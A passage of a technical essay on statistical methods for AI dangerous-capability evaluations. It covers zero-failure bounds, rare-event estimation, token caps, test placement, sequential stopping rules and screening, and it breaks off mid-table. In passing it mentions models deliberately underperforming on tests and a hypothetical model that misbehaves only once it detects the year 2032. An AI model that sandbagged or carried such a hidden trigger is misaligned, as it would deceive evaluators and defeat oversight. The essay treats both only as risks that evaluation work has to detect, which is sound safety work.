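A low failure rate can still produce many failures across many users. A rate of 0.01%, which takes nearly 30,000 clean trials to rule out, would mean 100 failures in every million relevant requests. That is far too many if each failure is a working recipe for a weapon, but a developer may reasonably accept 100 offensive remarks.

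### Zeros in developers' reports

A reader can calculate a bound only if the developer publishes the number of trials. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for one zero or near-zero result from each of eight developers, in documents dated between January 2025 and August 2026, and found that three developers gave the number of trials.

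| Developer and model | Result | Zero-failure bound if each counted unit is an independent trial |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 runs of one task | 26% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges, 30 attempts at each | 53% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 hacking challenges, 5 to 30 attempts at each | 21% |

The claims that Singh selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft did not include the number of trials. Microsoft, for instance, reported a 0% rate of self-harm failures without stating how many prompts it used. Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral. The search favoured each developer's earliest suitable document, so the audit can't show how common the omission is.

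Singh reports the counts but not the bounds, and warns against treating tasks and attempts as interchangeable units. Counting all 120 of Claude's attempts as separate trials, rather than the four challenges, would lower its bound from 53% to 2.5%, but that would be right only if the challenges were equally hard and every attempt had the same chance of success.

A test with few challenges can still give strong evidence. If a model over the cyber threshold would solve half of such challenges, it would fail all 13 only about once in 8,000 times. A developer who reports "0 of 13" can therefore make the result more useful by also reporting the share of challenges that a model over the threshold would be expected to solve, which a positive control measures.

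### Estimating rates too low to observe

Several research groups have tried to estimate rare events without waiting for them to happen. A model that refuses a question almost every time still has some small probability of answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate this probability for each question in a test set, take the ten highest, and fit a line showing how the highest probability grows with the number of questions. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

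They tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough to tell a remote risk from a likely one. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. Most of the experiments also measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, or a keyword from it, rather than the probability that it would give useful instructions in general.

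Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original is a thousandth as likely to give each one. The estimated rate for the original is 100 × 0.001/500, or 0.02%. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original would probably have produced no harmful ones.

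On small open models, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automated judge. The researchers checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, so their estimates for events much rarer than one in 10,000 are largely unchecked. If the unsafe version rarely produces some type of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples won't show the error.

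Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a version of it that no longer refuses. They measure how often different blends comply with a harmful request, then extend the straight-line trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to distinguish requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 runs from those it never complied with. This tests how well the method ranks requests, so it doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate. Pernice and Aranguri observed the trend in one small model and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

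Other methods search for the inputs that cause failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that failures on simple maths problems cluster. One fraction, 2/7, appeared in about 82% of one model's failures on one type of problem. By sampling such inputs more often and correcting for the oversampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs. But their method needs some observed failures to start, and they left out the cases where failures were too rare, which matter most to an evaluator who has seen none.

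*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, without access to model weights. Each stage keeps the prompts with the worst results and generates variations on them for the next stage. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth, the final event has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The paper used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long outputs. The prompts are artificial strings, so the estimates are useful for comparing models but don't predict rates in real use. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the event. Output length does this, but a score for weapon protocols may not, because a protocol with one fatal mistake may score no higher than one with ten.

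All of these estimates could be too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a way to prove that a harmful answer has at least a certain probability. The method explores possible continuations of an answer, favouring those that look harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The true total can't be lower than this sum. For one question about making an explosive, ordinary sampling from a small Llama model found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of about 5%, while the new method proved a rate of at least about one in two million. This kind of result can show that a model isn't perfectly safe, but it can't show that a model is safe.

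Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that examining a model's internals is more promising than sampling, because a failure that is almost impossible under test conditions can become common when conditions change. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. The experiments so far have used very small models.

These methods are also limited for measuring dangerous capabilities, because most of them estimate how often a model does something it can do but usually refuses to do. An evaluator can often measure capability more directly by testing a version of the model without refusals. If a model rarely writes a correct protocol because the biology is difficult for it, removing its refusals won't make it better at virology, and evaluators have no unsafe version that would give them more successes to sample. Tail estimation therefore seems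 most useful for testing safeguards and estimating rates of rare misbehaviour.

### When to stop buying trials

Engineers ran into the same limit with flight software decades ago. For the most critical systems, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 computers running continuously. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that such testing was infeasible. They also argued that running several separately written programs together would not solve the problem, because testing could not show that the programs fail independently. Aviation regulators instead rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed, wrote and checked the software.

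Dangerous capabilities are harder to test for than rare weather events because attackers choose their inputs, but easier in that many of them show up often once a model has them. Before testing, an evaluator can check whether a capability is likely to show up often enough to detect by multiplying the number of independent trials the budget allows by the event rate expected from a model just over the threshold. The result is the average number of events such a model would produce in the test.

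If that number is 3 or more, a clean result will rule out the rate with 95% confidence, and the evaluator should run only enough trials to reach 3. If it is between 0.7 and 3, a clean result will cut the odds that the model has crossed the threshold by a factor of 2 to 20, assuming that a model below the threshold never produces the event. The trials are worth running only if a cut of that size could change the decision. If the number is below 0.7, the evaluator should keep a small exploratory search, because a lucky success would still prove the capability, and move the rest of the money to other categories.

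The best place to move money is often within the same category. Tripling the rate at which trials expose a dangerous model raises the expected number of failures as much as tripling the number of trials. In the biology example, 200 trials at a 0.5% rate give an expected 1 failure, and reaching 3 would take about 400 more trials, or about $40,000 at $100 each. Better tools and prompts would be a better use of the money if they could raise the rate to 1.5% for less than that without also raising it for acceptable models.

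If no method within the budget raises the rate enough, the developer can treat the threshold as crossed and pay for safeguards. The evaluator can then use the remaining trials on categories where finding no failures would be informative. In that case, the biology entry in the final report should state that 200 trials produced no events and that a rate of up to 1.5% remains possible.

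## Setting task difficulty and compute within a category

Letting a model work for longer is one of the simplest ways to make a test more likely to expose a dangerous model. Most agent tests stop an attempt once the model has used a set number of tokens, so within a category the evaluator can spend compute on more tasks, harder tasks or more tokens per attempt.

A billion tokens is enough for five attempts at each of 80 hacking tasks if each attempt is capped at 2.5 million tokens. With a cap of 50 million, it is guaranteed to cover only 20 attempts, or five at each of four tasks. An average over four tasks is very imprecise, but if the tasks that matter take more than 2.5 million tokens, the 400 shorter attempts will not detect the capability at all.

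### What longer attempts reveal

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported how models performed when AISI and Irregular raised their compute caps. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on some of its private cyber tasks, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns on its own. Both let models condense their earlier work so they could continue after filling their context window (the text a model can take in at once). Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

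*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds in other subjects. Six Anthropic and OpenAI models each attempted every task five times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and five times without it. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual cap.

| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap | Gain in points |
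|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 12 hard maths problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, partly because the usual caps were already high. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. This is plausible, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that the flat curve could also come from their grader or the simple software they built around the models.

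HealthBench scores levelled off only when the extra tokens went into longer attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. This helps only an attacker who can recognise the good answer. On the software benchmarks and FrontierMath, ten short attempts beat one long one only when the total budget was close to the full cap. Evaluators should usually lengthen attempts before repeating them on agent tasks, and do the opposite on question sets.

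The relationship between spending and success can differ even within one category. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending. But on a test of defensive investigation, the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some weaker ones.

### Why a cap cuts off the hardest tasks first

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model used to solve it, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A task that took a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore doesn't affect short tasks but stops models partway through long ones.

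AISI's clearest example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million tokens per expert hour. At that rate, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would cut off any attempt at a task that takes an expert more than about 100 minutes.

However, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation (0.32, where 1 means identical rankings) between how hard people rated coding tasks and how many tokens agents used on them. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. Human time seems good enough to set a cap for a whole suite, but not for a single task.

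The token cap has a large effect on a model's *time horizon*, which here means the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate for frontier models on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend over the past year's models about 60% steeper. Lyptus Research found a similar effect at a 50% success rate. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

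The 14-hour figure is very uncertain because it extends the curve beyond any task in the suite. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described the suite in May 2026, when its longest task took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. The suite had no hard tasks left for that model, so money would have been better spent on new hard tasks than on longer attempts.

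AISI keeps the low cap because it makes models comparable over time and stops scores from bunching at the top. A low cap makes sense for comparing models but not for ruling out a capability. An evaluator who wants to do both can run each attempt at the high cap and record how much of the budget it had used when it succeeded, which gives the score at every lower cap without extra runs. These lower-cap scores are approximate because an agent may work differently if it expects a smaller budget (METR, 2026).

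### Finding a cap that is high enough

AISI is trying to define *minimum informative budgets* by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve stops growing as compute increases. The budget would be the smallest compute cap at which that set has stopped growing. Below that cap, a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test for whether a score is still rising. They take the gain between half the cap and the full cap and convert it to a gain per tenfold increase in tokens:

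growth = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

They call growth of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens weak. On AISI's 71 cyber tasks, with five attempts each, the curve counts as flat if one of the 355 attempts succeeds between 25 million and 50 million tokens, and as rising if two do. That difference is too small to rely on for a single model. But the success rates of all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on this suite were still rising at 50 million tokens, which is good evidence that the minimum informative budget for these tasks is higher.

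A curve can also flatten because of a time limit or because the agent loses track of its earlier work, and better software might make it rise again. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), observes that the largest useful token budget grows over time. A cap that was high enough for one model may therefore be too low for its successor.

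If the success rate keeps rising with compute, there is no natural place to stop, and the evaluator has to decide which attackers the test should represent. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) contrast typical safety evaluations, which cost under $100, with a state that could easily spend $10 million on running a model. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every 25-fold increase added another 25 percentage points, reaching 80% would take about 31 billion tokens. At $10 per 50 million tokens, that is about $6,250 per attempt, and the state could afford 1,600 attempts. Nobody has checked that the trend continues that far, but a test capped at 2 million tokens can't rule out this attack.

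Cost is a poor reason to keep the cap low for cyber tasks. AISI's average attempt cost about $10 under the 50-million cap, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, roughly as much as 24 hours of a biologist's time at the $150 an hour assumed earlier. The cost could be several times higher with a more expensive model, and long attempts also take up days of the time available before release.

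Irregular suggests tracking the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It usually falls as the cap rises, then climbs again as failed attempts run longer. AISI proposes using the minimum to choose a cap. This method seems better suited to estimating what an attack would cost than to ruling one out. If an attempt costs $0.40 at the lower cap in AISI's example and $10 at the higher one, the lower cap has the lower cost per success ($8 versus $33), but the model may never solve the hardest tasks at that cap.

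A check that uses less compute is to extend a sample of the attempts that the cap stopped. Suppose it stopped 100 of the 400 attempts in the billion-token example. Extending 20 of them, chosen at random from different tasks, to 50 million tokens each would take at most 950 million more tokens. If none of the 20 succeeds, the zero-failure bound is 14%, so up to about 14 of the 100 might have succeeded with 50 million tokens. A similar check could test the suspicion that a one-million-token limit lowered Mythos 5.1's performance on RNA design.

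A report should also state how it counts tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts cached input, which the model has already processed, in full. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts it at a tenth and counts output double. An attempt with 9 million cached tokens, half a million of new input and half a million of output counts as 10 million tokens by the first method and 2.4 million by the second. Dollar caps penalise expensive models. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly at low dollar caps but could get the best results when the cap was high enough.

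### Placing tests along a scale of danger

More compute can't reveal a capability that none of the tasks require. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a way to think about task difficulty. It places every test on a single scale of danger, such as 0 to 10. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, r, which measures how well the tests there reveal a model that has reached that level. Tests above the model's true level always fail, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test succeeds.

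An evaluator misses a crossing if every test between the threshold and the model's true level fails to reveal it. A very narrow band of the scale, of width du, misses with probability 1 − r(u)du. Multiplying these probabilities across all the bands gives:

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from the threshold to the true level

When the rate is constant, the integral is the rate times the distance. With the threshold at 5, true danger at 10 and a rate of 0.5, the probability of a miss is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. If the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, the integral is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the probability of a miss rises to about 41%. A token cap that is too low could have the same effect, because harder tests detect less when the model can't finish them.

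The table adds two other ways of placing the tests, along with a model that has only just crossed the threshold.

| Detection rate from 5 to 6 | Detection rate from 6 to 10 | Chance of a miss, true level 6 | Chance of a miss, true level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 61% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 61% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 90% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 8% | 8% |

The last row has the same total effort as the first, but all of it goes to tests just above the threshold. It does at least as well in both cases, because every model that has crossed the threshold can in principle pass those tests. If the only aim is to detect a crossing, then by the formula, tests just past the threshold are better than the most extreme ones.

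Bova and colleagues nevertheless advise balancing tests near the current frontier with tests of higher severity. In their simulations, evaluators who tested only near the frontier fell further and further behind the true level of danger. Those who concentrated on a distant threshold could not see models approaching it, which left them less time to prepare. Tests on both sides of a threshold are also useful because it may be in the wrong place.

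Another reason not to copy the last row too literally is that the formula treats tests as independent, and fifty tests of nearly the same skill are not. If there is a 20% chance that weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance by the model makes every test fail, the 8% chance of a miss rises to 27%, and the 41% chance rises to 53%.

The single scale is also a strong assumption. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a model that passes a hard test may well fail an easier one. Bova and colleagues' model also leaves out false alarms, and its detection rates are only illustrative. They found it difficult to infer real rates from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator. The formula is useful for comparing ways of placing tests, but an evaluator shouldn't put its 8% figure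 in a safety report.

### When the budget can't cover the hardest tasks

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, defines a good evaluation as one that covers tasks ranging from those the model solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time. In METR's data, doubling the time a task takes a person roughly doubles the cost of running a model on it. Bova assumes that an evaluator who is short of money drops the hardest tasks first.

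Suppose the window of task lengths runs from 15 minutes to 16 hours, which is six doublings, with equally many tasks in each. Tasks of 8 to 16 hours account for half the total cost. Half the budget still covers about 84% of the tasks, up to a length of about 8 hours. A tenth of the budget covers nearly half the tasks, but none longer than about 1 hour 50 minutes. Reporting only that half the tasks were run would greatly understate this cut.

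Bova simulates two kinds of score as models improve between 2025 and 2030 and cross a threshold set at tasks that take a person about 12 days. A weighted score, which gives more credit for harder tasks, detected the crossing late or not at all unless the budget was nearly full. METR's method fits a curve of success against task length and uses it to estimate the model's time horizon. This method worked well even when the budget was cut heavily, because results on shorter tasks help to locate the curve.

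That is a good reason to record how long each task takes a person. But the simulation generated its results from the same kind of curve that METR's method fits, which gives the method an advantage it may not have with real models. If a model's performance rises or falls sharply beyond a certain task length, the shorter tasks won't show it. So it seems wise to keep a few of the hardest tasks even when the budget is tight, and to drop some of medium difficulty instead.

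Choosing tasks carefully can free some of the budget. *SecProbe* (2026) starts with 150 cybersecurity tasks and adds new ones at the ability levels that the existing tasks measure poorly. It reached its target precision with 94 new tasks, compared with 178 when it added them at random. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) warns that choosing tasks only for how informative they are tends to select very hard tasks that are similar to each other, so it spreads its choices across difficulty levels.

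An evaluator who runs only some of a benchmark's tasks should measure the savings in money rather than tasks. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), running a fifth of the tasks in one software benchmark cost between $41 and $80, depending on how the researchers chose them, compared with about $225 for the whole set. The most expensive selection therefore cost more than a third as much as the full benchmark.

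### Depth or coverage

The choice is hardest when an evaluator doesn't have the budget for deep tests in every category. Suppose 3 billion tokens have to cover agent tasks in 30 categories. An even split with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt allows 40 attempts per category. If all 1,200 attempts fail, the evaluator can report a zero-failure bound of about 7% in every category. That bound is falsely reassuring if a model over the threshold needs 30 million tokens to finish the relevant task, as with The Last Ones, because the model would fail under the cap no matter how many attempts it was given.

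The same number of tokens would cover ten attempts in each of six categories, with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. A model that succeeded 30% of the time at that cap would fail all ten less than 3% of the time. GPT-5.5 had about that success rate on The Last Ones, in tests that allowed up to 100 million tokens. The other 24 categories would get no attempts, so the choice of the six matters a great deal, and the report would have to list the rest as untested.

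Most evaluators will probably want a mixture of short and long attempts. Short attempts are a good use of the budget in categories where earlier models' scores levelled off early, or where the attackers of concern have little money. In other categories, a few short attempts are still worth running in case one succeeds, but evaluators should report a failure as "not solved within 2.5 million tokens", not as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

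## Stopping early and escalating as results arrive

The budgets described so far fix the number of attempts before anyone sees a result. Results arrive one at a time, though, and some answers become clear long before the trials run out. If a model completes a dangerous task on each of its first three attempts, the next 47 will add very little information, and the evaluator could spend them on a category still in doubt. But the evaluator has to choose a stopping rule before testing starts, because improvising one makes errors more common.

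### Why repeated checking inflates errors

Suppose a 5% success rate on a dangerous task would be acceptable, but a 20% rate would be worrying. An evaluator plans 50 trials and will clear the model if it succeeds five times or fewer. A model with a 20% success rate would pass 4.8% of the time.

An evaluator could instead check after every trial and clear the model as soon as a model with a 20% success rate would have had so few successes less than 5% of the time. This rule clears the model after 14 trials with no successes, 22 with one, 30 with two, 37 with three, 44 with four or 50 with five. Any one of these checks alone would clear a 20% model less than 5% of the time, but together they clear it about 12% of the time, because it has six chances to hit a run of failures and later successes can't undo a clearance. With no limit on the number of trials, the rule would eventually clear every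 20% model.

Stopping early does no harm when the remaining trials can't change the result. Under the 50-trial plan, the evaluator can stop at the sixth success, because a model is cleared only if it has five or fewer. For a model that succeeds on 20% of trials, this happens after 30 trials on average. Stopping early saves almost no trials on a safe model, because the evaluator can't be sure of clearing it until the 45th failure.

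Medical researchers usually solve the problem by looking only a few times and applying a stricter standard at each look. With five looks, one common method replaces the usual 5% significance level with about 1.6% each time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI benchmarks. It suits evaluators who receive graded transcripts in daily batches. However, they must fix the number of looks in advance, and a test that runs to the end needs roughly a fifth more trials.

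### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s for quality control. It allows a check after every trial. Here is how it works in the example, with 5% limits on both false alarms and false clearances.

1. Start with a ratio of 1. The ratio compares how well the worrying rate and the acceptable rate explain the results so far.
2. After each success, multiply the ratio by 0.20/0.05, or 4. After each failure, multiply it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.
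3. If the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, flag the model. If it falls to 1/19, clear it. Otherwise run another trial.

In this example, one success outweighs about eight failures, so testing stops after 3 straight successes or 18 straight failures. For other error limits, the stopping points are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the limit for false alarms and β is the limit for false clearances. The evaluator can work out the rule beforehand and give it to staff as a table.

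| Successes so far | Clear the model at trial | Flag the model if the latest success came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | – |
| 1 | 27 | – |
| 2 | 36 | – |
| 3 | 45 | 10 |
| 4 | 54 | 19 |
| 5 | 63 | 28 |

Wald's approximation gives an average of about 28 trials if the true rate is 5% and 19 if it is 20%. The usual formula for a fixed-length test with the same error limits gives about 46. Exact calculation raises these figures to 31, 23 and 50, because successes come in whole numbers and the last one usually pushes the likelihood ratio well past its threshold of 19. The sequential test saves about 40% of the trials on a safe model and more than half on a dangerous one.

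*AgentAssay* (2026), which uses Wald's test to check whether an AI agent's pass rate has dropped, cites a theorem that no sequential test with the same error limits needs fewer trials on average at either of the two rates the test is designed to distinguish. The theorem doesn't cover rates in between, and at about 11% the average rises to around 36 trials by Wald's approximation. Individual tests can also run long, with about 12% lasting more than 50 trials even when the true rate is 5%.

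Sequential testing helps much less with rare events. In the earlier biology example, one complete protocol would end the test. But ruling out the 0.5% event rate with 95% confidence takes 598 clean trials, and if the model is safe, the evaluator has to run all of them.

### Guarantees that hold at every look

Wald's test requires two specific rates. The *e-process*, a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis, is more flexible and works like a bet.

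Suppose an evaluator starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the model succeeds at least 20% of the time. Each time the model fails, the money is multiplied by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and each time it succeeds, the money is cut to a quarter. If the true success rate is exactly 20%, the game is fair, since 0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1. If the rate is higher, the evaluator loses money on average. Either way, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every trial, clear the model if the money reaches $20, and wrongly clear it at most 5% of the time. Reaching $20 takes 18 straight failures, as in Wald's test, but the evaluator can also stop or continue for any reason without weakening the guarantee.

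A *confidence sequence* extends this to a range of rates. The evaluator places a bet against each possible success rate and keeps the rates whose bets haven't yet reached $20. With 95% confidence, the true rate stays inside the range at every look. Statisticians call such guarantees *anytime-valid*.

The same logic holds when the evaluator picks each question in light of earlier answers, as red teamers do. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies this logic to audits in which experts must annotate the model's outputs. A red team could follow up a suspicious answer and still report a valid error rate, as long as it wrote down the hypothesis and the betting rule before starting.

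Separate guarantees for many categories require many trials. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, considers estimating an average over J equally weighted groups. In a simple symmetric case, combining separately valid ranges for each group gives a range at least √J times as wide as pooling the data does, and reaching a decision takes on the order of J times as many trials. For 30 categories, the range is at least about 5.5 times as wide and a decision takes roughly 30 times as many trials. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually have to accept this, because each category has its own threshold.

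### What the new methods save

Several recent papers apply these ideas to language models. *CELEUS* (2026) builds confidence sequences for a model's average score. It uses a smaller model's scores as guesses for unlabelled questions, then corrects them with the labels it collects. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from AISI that stops testing once a Bayesian estimate is precise enough. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) chooses which prompt to run next to count how many prompts have a pass rate above a given level. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses earlier models' results to choose questions for a new model.

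| Source | Saving | Where it shrank | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CELEUS* | 54% to 62% of labels on three benchmarks | 29% on open-ended toxicity scoring | The question pool is a random sample of the questions of interest |
| Pilditch | 57% to 97% of planned trials in nine settings | Smallest for mid-range scores | Questions in a group are interchangeable and come in random order |
| Arviv and colleagues | 80% of examples, for a range of ±2.5 points | Usually none for two models within 1.2 points of each other | Examples are independent |
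| Kher and colleagues | 43% to 44% of runs on two agent benchmarks | None on JailbreakBench at a 95% level | Prompts are independent |
| Hsu and Shekhar | No method best throughout | When the new model differed from earlier ones | Past models answered the same questions |

These percentages depend heavily on the comparison. CELEUS needed 3,242 labels on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, to get an interval 5 points wide, compared with 8,144 for a standard e-process. But an ordinary interval of that width needs at most about 1,540 randomly chosen questions if the evaluator fixes the number in advance and looks once. Being able to stop at any time roughly doubled the number of labels in this case, so it makes sense only when a clear result is likely to come early.

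Pilditch measured savings against a plan that asked about 200 questions ten times each, and expects smaller savings for plans with fewer trials. In one setting, testing stopped after 54 of the 2,000 planned trials, so at least 146 questions went unasked. That may be fine for estimating an average, but if only one question in the set would elicit a working weapon protocol, there is at least a 73% chance that the evaluator never asked it.

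The tool includes a safeguard for rare successes. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the range by five before checking whether to stop. The lowest score in the nine main settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered the safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately.

A method can also be less reliable than its stated confidence suggests. In one of Pilditch's simulations, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. The tool guarantees a narrow range, but that range can still miss the true value. *CELEUS* reports a similar problem with a rival method, Cer-Eval, which missed the true value 16% of the time in a simulation despite a claimed limit of 5%. Cer-Eval used the same data to group the questions and to calculate the range. CELEUS missed 2% of the time.

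CELEUS also has difficulty with small question sets, because its range includes an allowance for the chance that the pool differs from the wider population of questions. Labelling more of the pool doesn't shrink this allowance, which is about ±6.6 points for a pool of 500 with the paper's settings. A pool smaller than about 3,500 questions couldn't give a 5-point range even if experts labelled every answer, and many sets of expert-written biology questions are far smaller than that.

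Hsu and Shekhar's results are a reason to be cautious about relying on past models. In their tests on synthetic data, choosing questions at random often did about as well as more elaborate rules. Past results helped less when the new model was unlike its predecessors, and evaluators most need to catch models of that kind, such as one with an unexpected jump in virology.

Most of these methods stop when an estimate is precise, but an evaluator checking a threshold can often stop sooner. For example, a range of 1% to 15% is imprecise, but it lies wholly below a worrying rate of 20%. Arviv and colleagues include a rule that stops when the score is confidently above or below a set level.

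### Escalating from a screening test

The evaluator also has to decide when to move from a screening test to an in-depth evaluation. Google's alert thresholds, described earlier, are a rule for this.

Suppose a model has crossed the threshold in 3 of 30 categories. Screening takes 5 hours per category, catches 95% of crossings and wrongly flags 20% of the other categories. An in-depth evaluation takes 100 hours and makes no errors.

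| Step | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Screen every category | 30 × 5 | 150 hours |
| Crossed categories flagged | 3 × 0.95 | 2.85 |
| Other categories flagged | 27 × 0.20 | 5.4 |
| Evaluate flagged categories in depth | 8.25 × 100 | 825 hours |
| Total | 150 + 825 | 975 hours |
| Crossings missed | 3 × 0.05 | 0.15 |

Evaluating all 30 categories in depth would take 3,000 hours and miss nothing. Screening them first saves about two thirds of that time but misses an average of 0.15 crossings. A screen saves time if it takes less time per category than an in-depth evaluation multiplied by the share of categories it rules out. Here the screen takes 5 hours and the limit is 72.5 hours, so even a much longer screen would save time.

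Most of the 975 hours go on false alarms. If doubling the screening time to 10 hours halved the false alarms and caught just as many crossings, the total would fall to 855 hours. A more sensitive screen might catch 99% of crossings but also flag 40% of the categories without one. That would raise the total to about 1,530 hours and reduce the expected number of missed crossings to 0.03, at 4,600 extra hours for each additional crossing caught. This could be worthwhile for a pandemic threat but a poor use of time for a milder harm, so the pass mark should differ between categories.

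A capped version of Wald's test can serve as the screen. The evaluator stops after at most 30 trials and escalates any category still undecided. With the 5% and 20% rates from before, the test clears 63% of safe categories and wrongly clears about 3% of dangerous ones. Arviv and colleagues measured a related saving across 206 vision-language models. Estimating every model's score to within 2 points took 50% of the examples, but dropping models as soon as they were clearly below 60 points reduced the share to 30%.

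In-depth evaluations also make errors. If they caught only 90% of the crossings they examined, the average number missed would rise from 0.15 to 0.44. The screen's 95% detection rate is also an assumption until someone tests it on positive controls. Twenty screening runs on controls would take as long as one in-depth evaluation. If the screen caught all twenty, we could say with 95% confidence that its true detection rate is at least 86%. The controls should differ from one another, since misses can share a cause.

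### Which categories are over the line

Two-stage screening treats each category separately. In the *thresholding bandit problem*, the evaluator instead divides a fixed total of trials among many categories to decide which ones have success rates above their thresholds. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", so researchers call each option (here, a category) an *arm*.

The difficulty of a category depends on its *gap*, Δ, the distance between its true success rate and its threshold. After n trials, the chance of putting the category on the wrong side of its threshold is at most about exp(−2nΔ²). To keep these chances roughly equal, the evaluator has to make nΔ² the same in every category, so a category with half the gap needs four times as many trials.

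If three categories share a 50% threshold and have true success rates of 10%, 30% and 60%, those rates are 40, 20 and 10 points from the threshold.

| True rate | Trials by gap | Chance of a wrong answer | Trials if split equally | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 1.6% | 44 | Almost zero |
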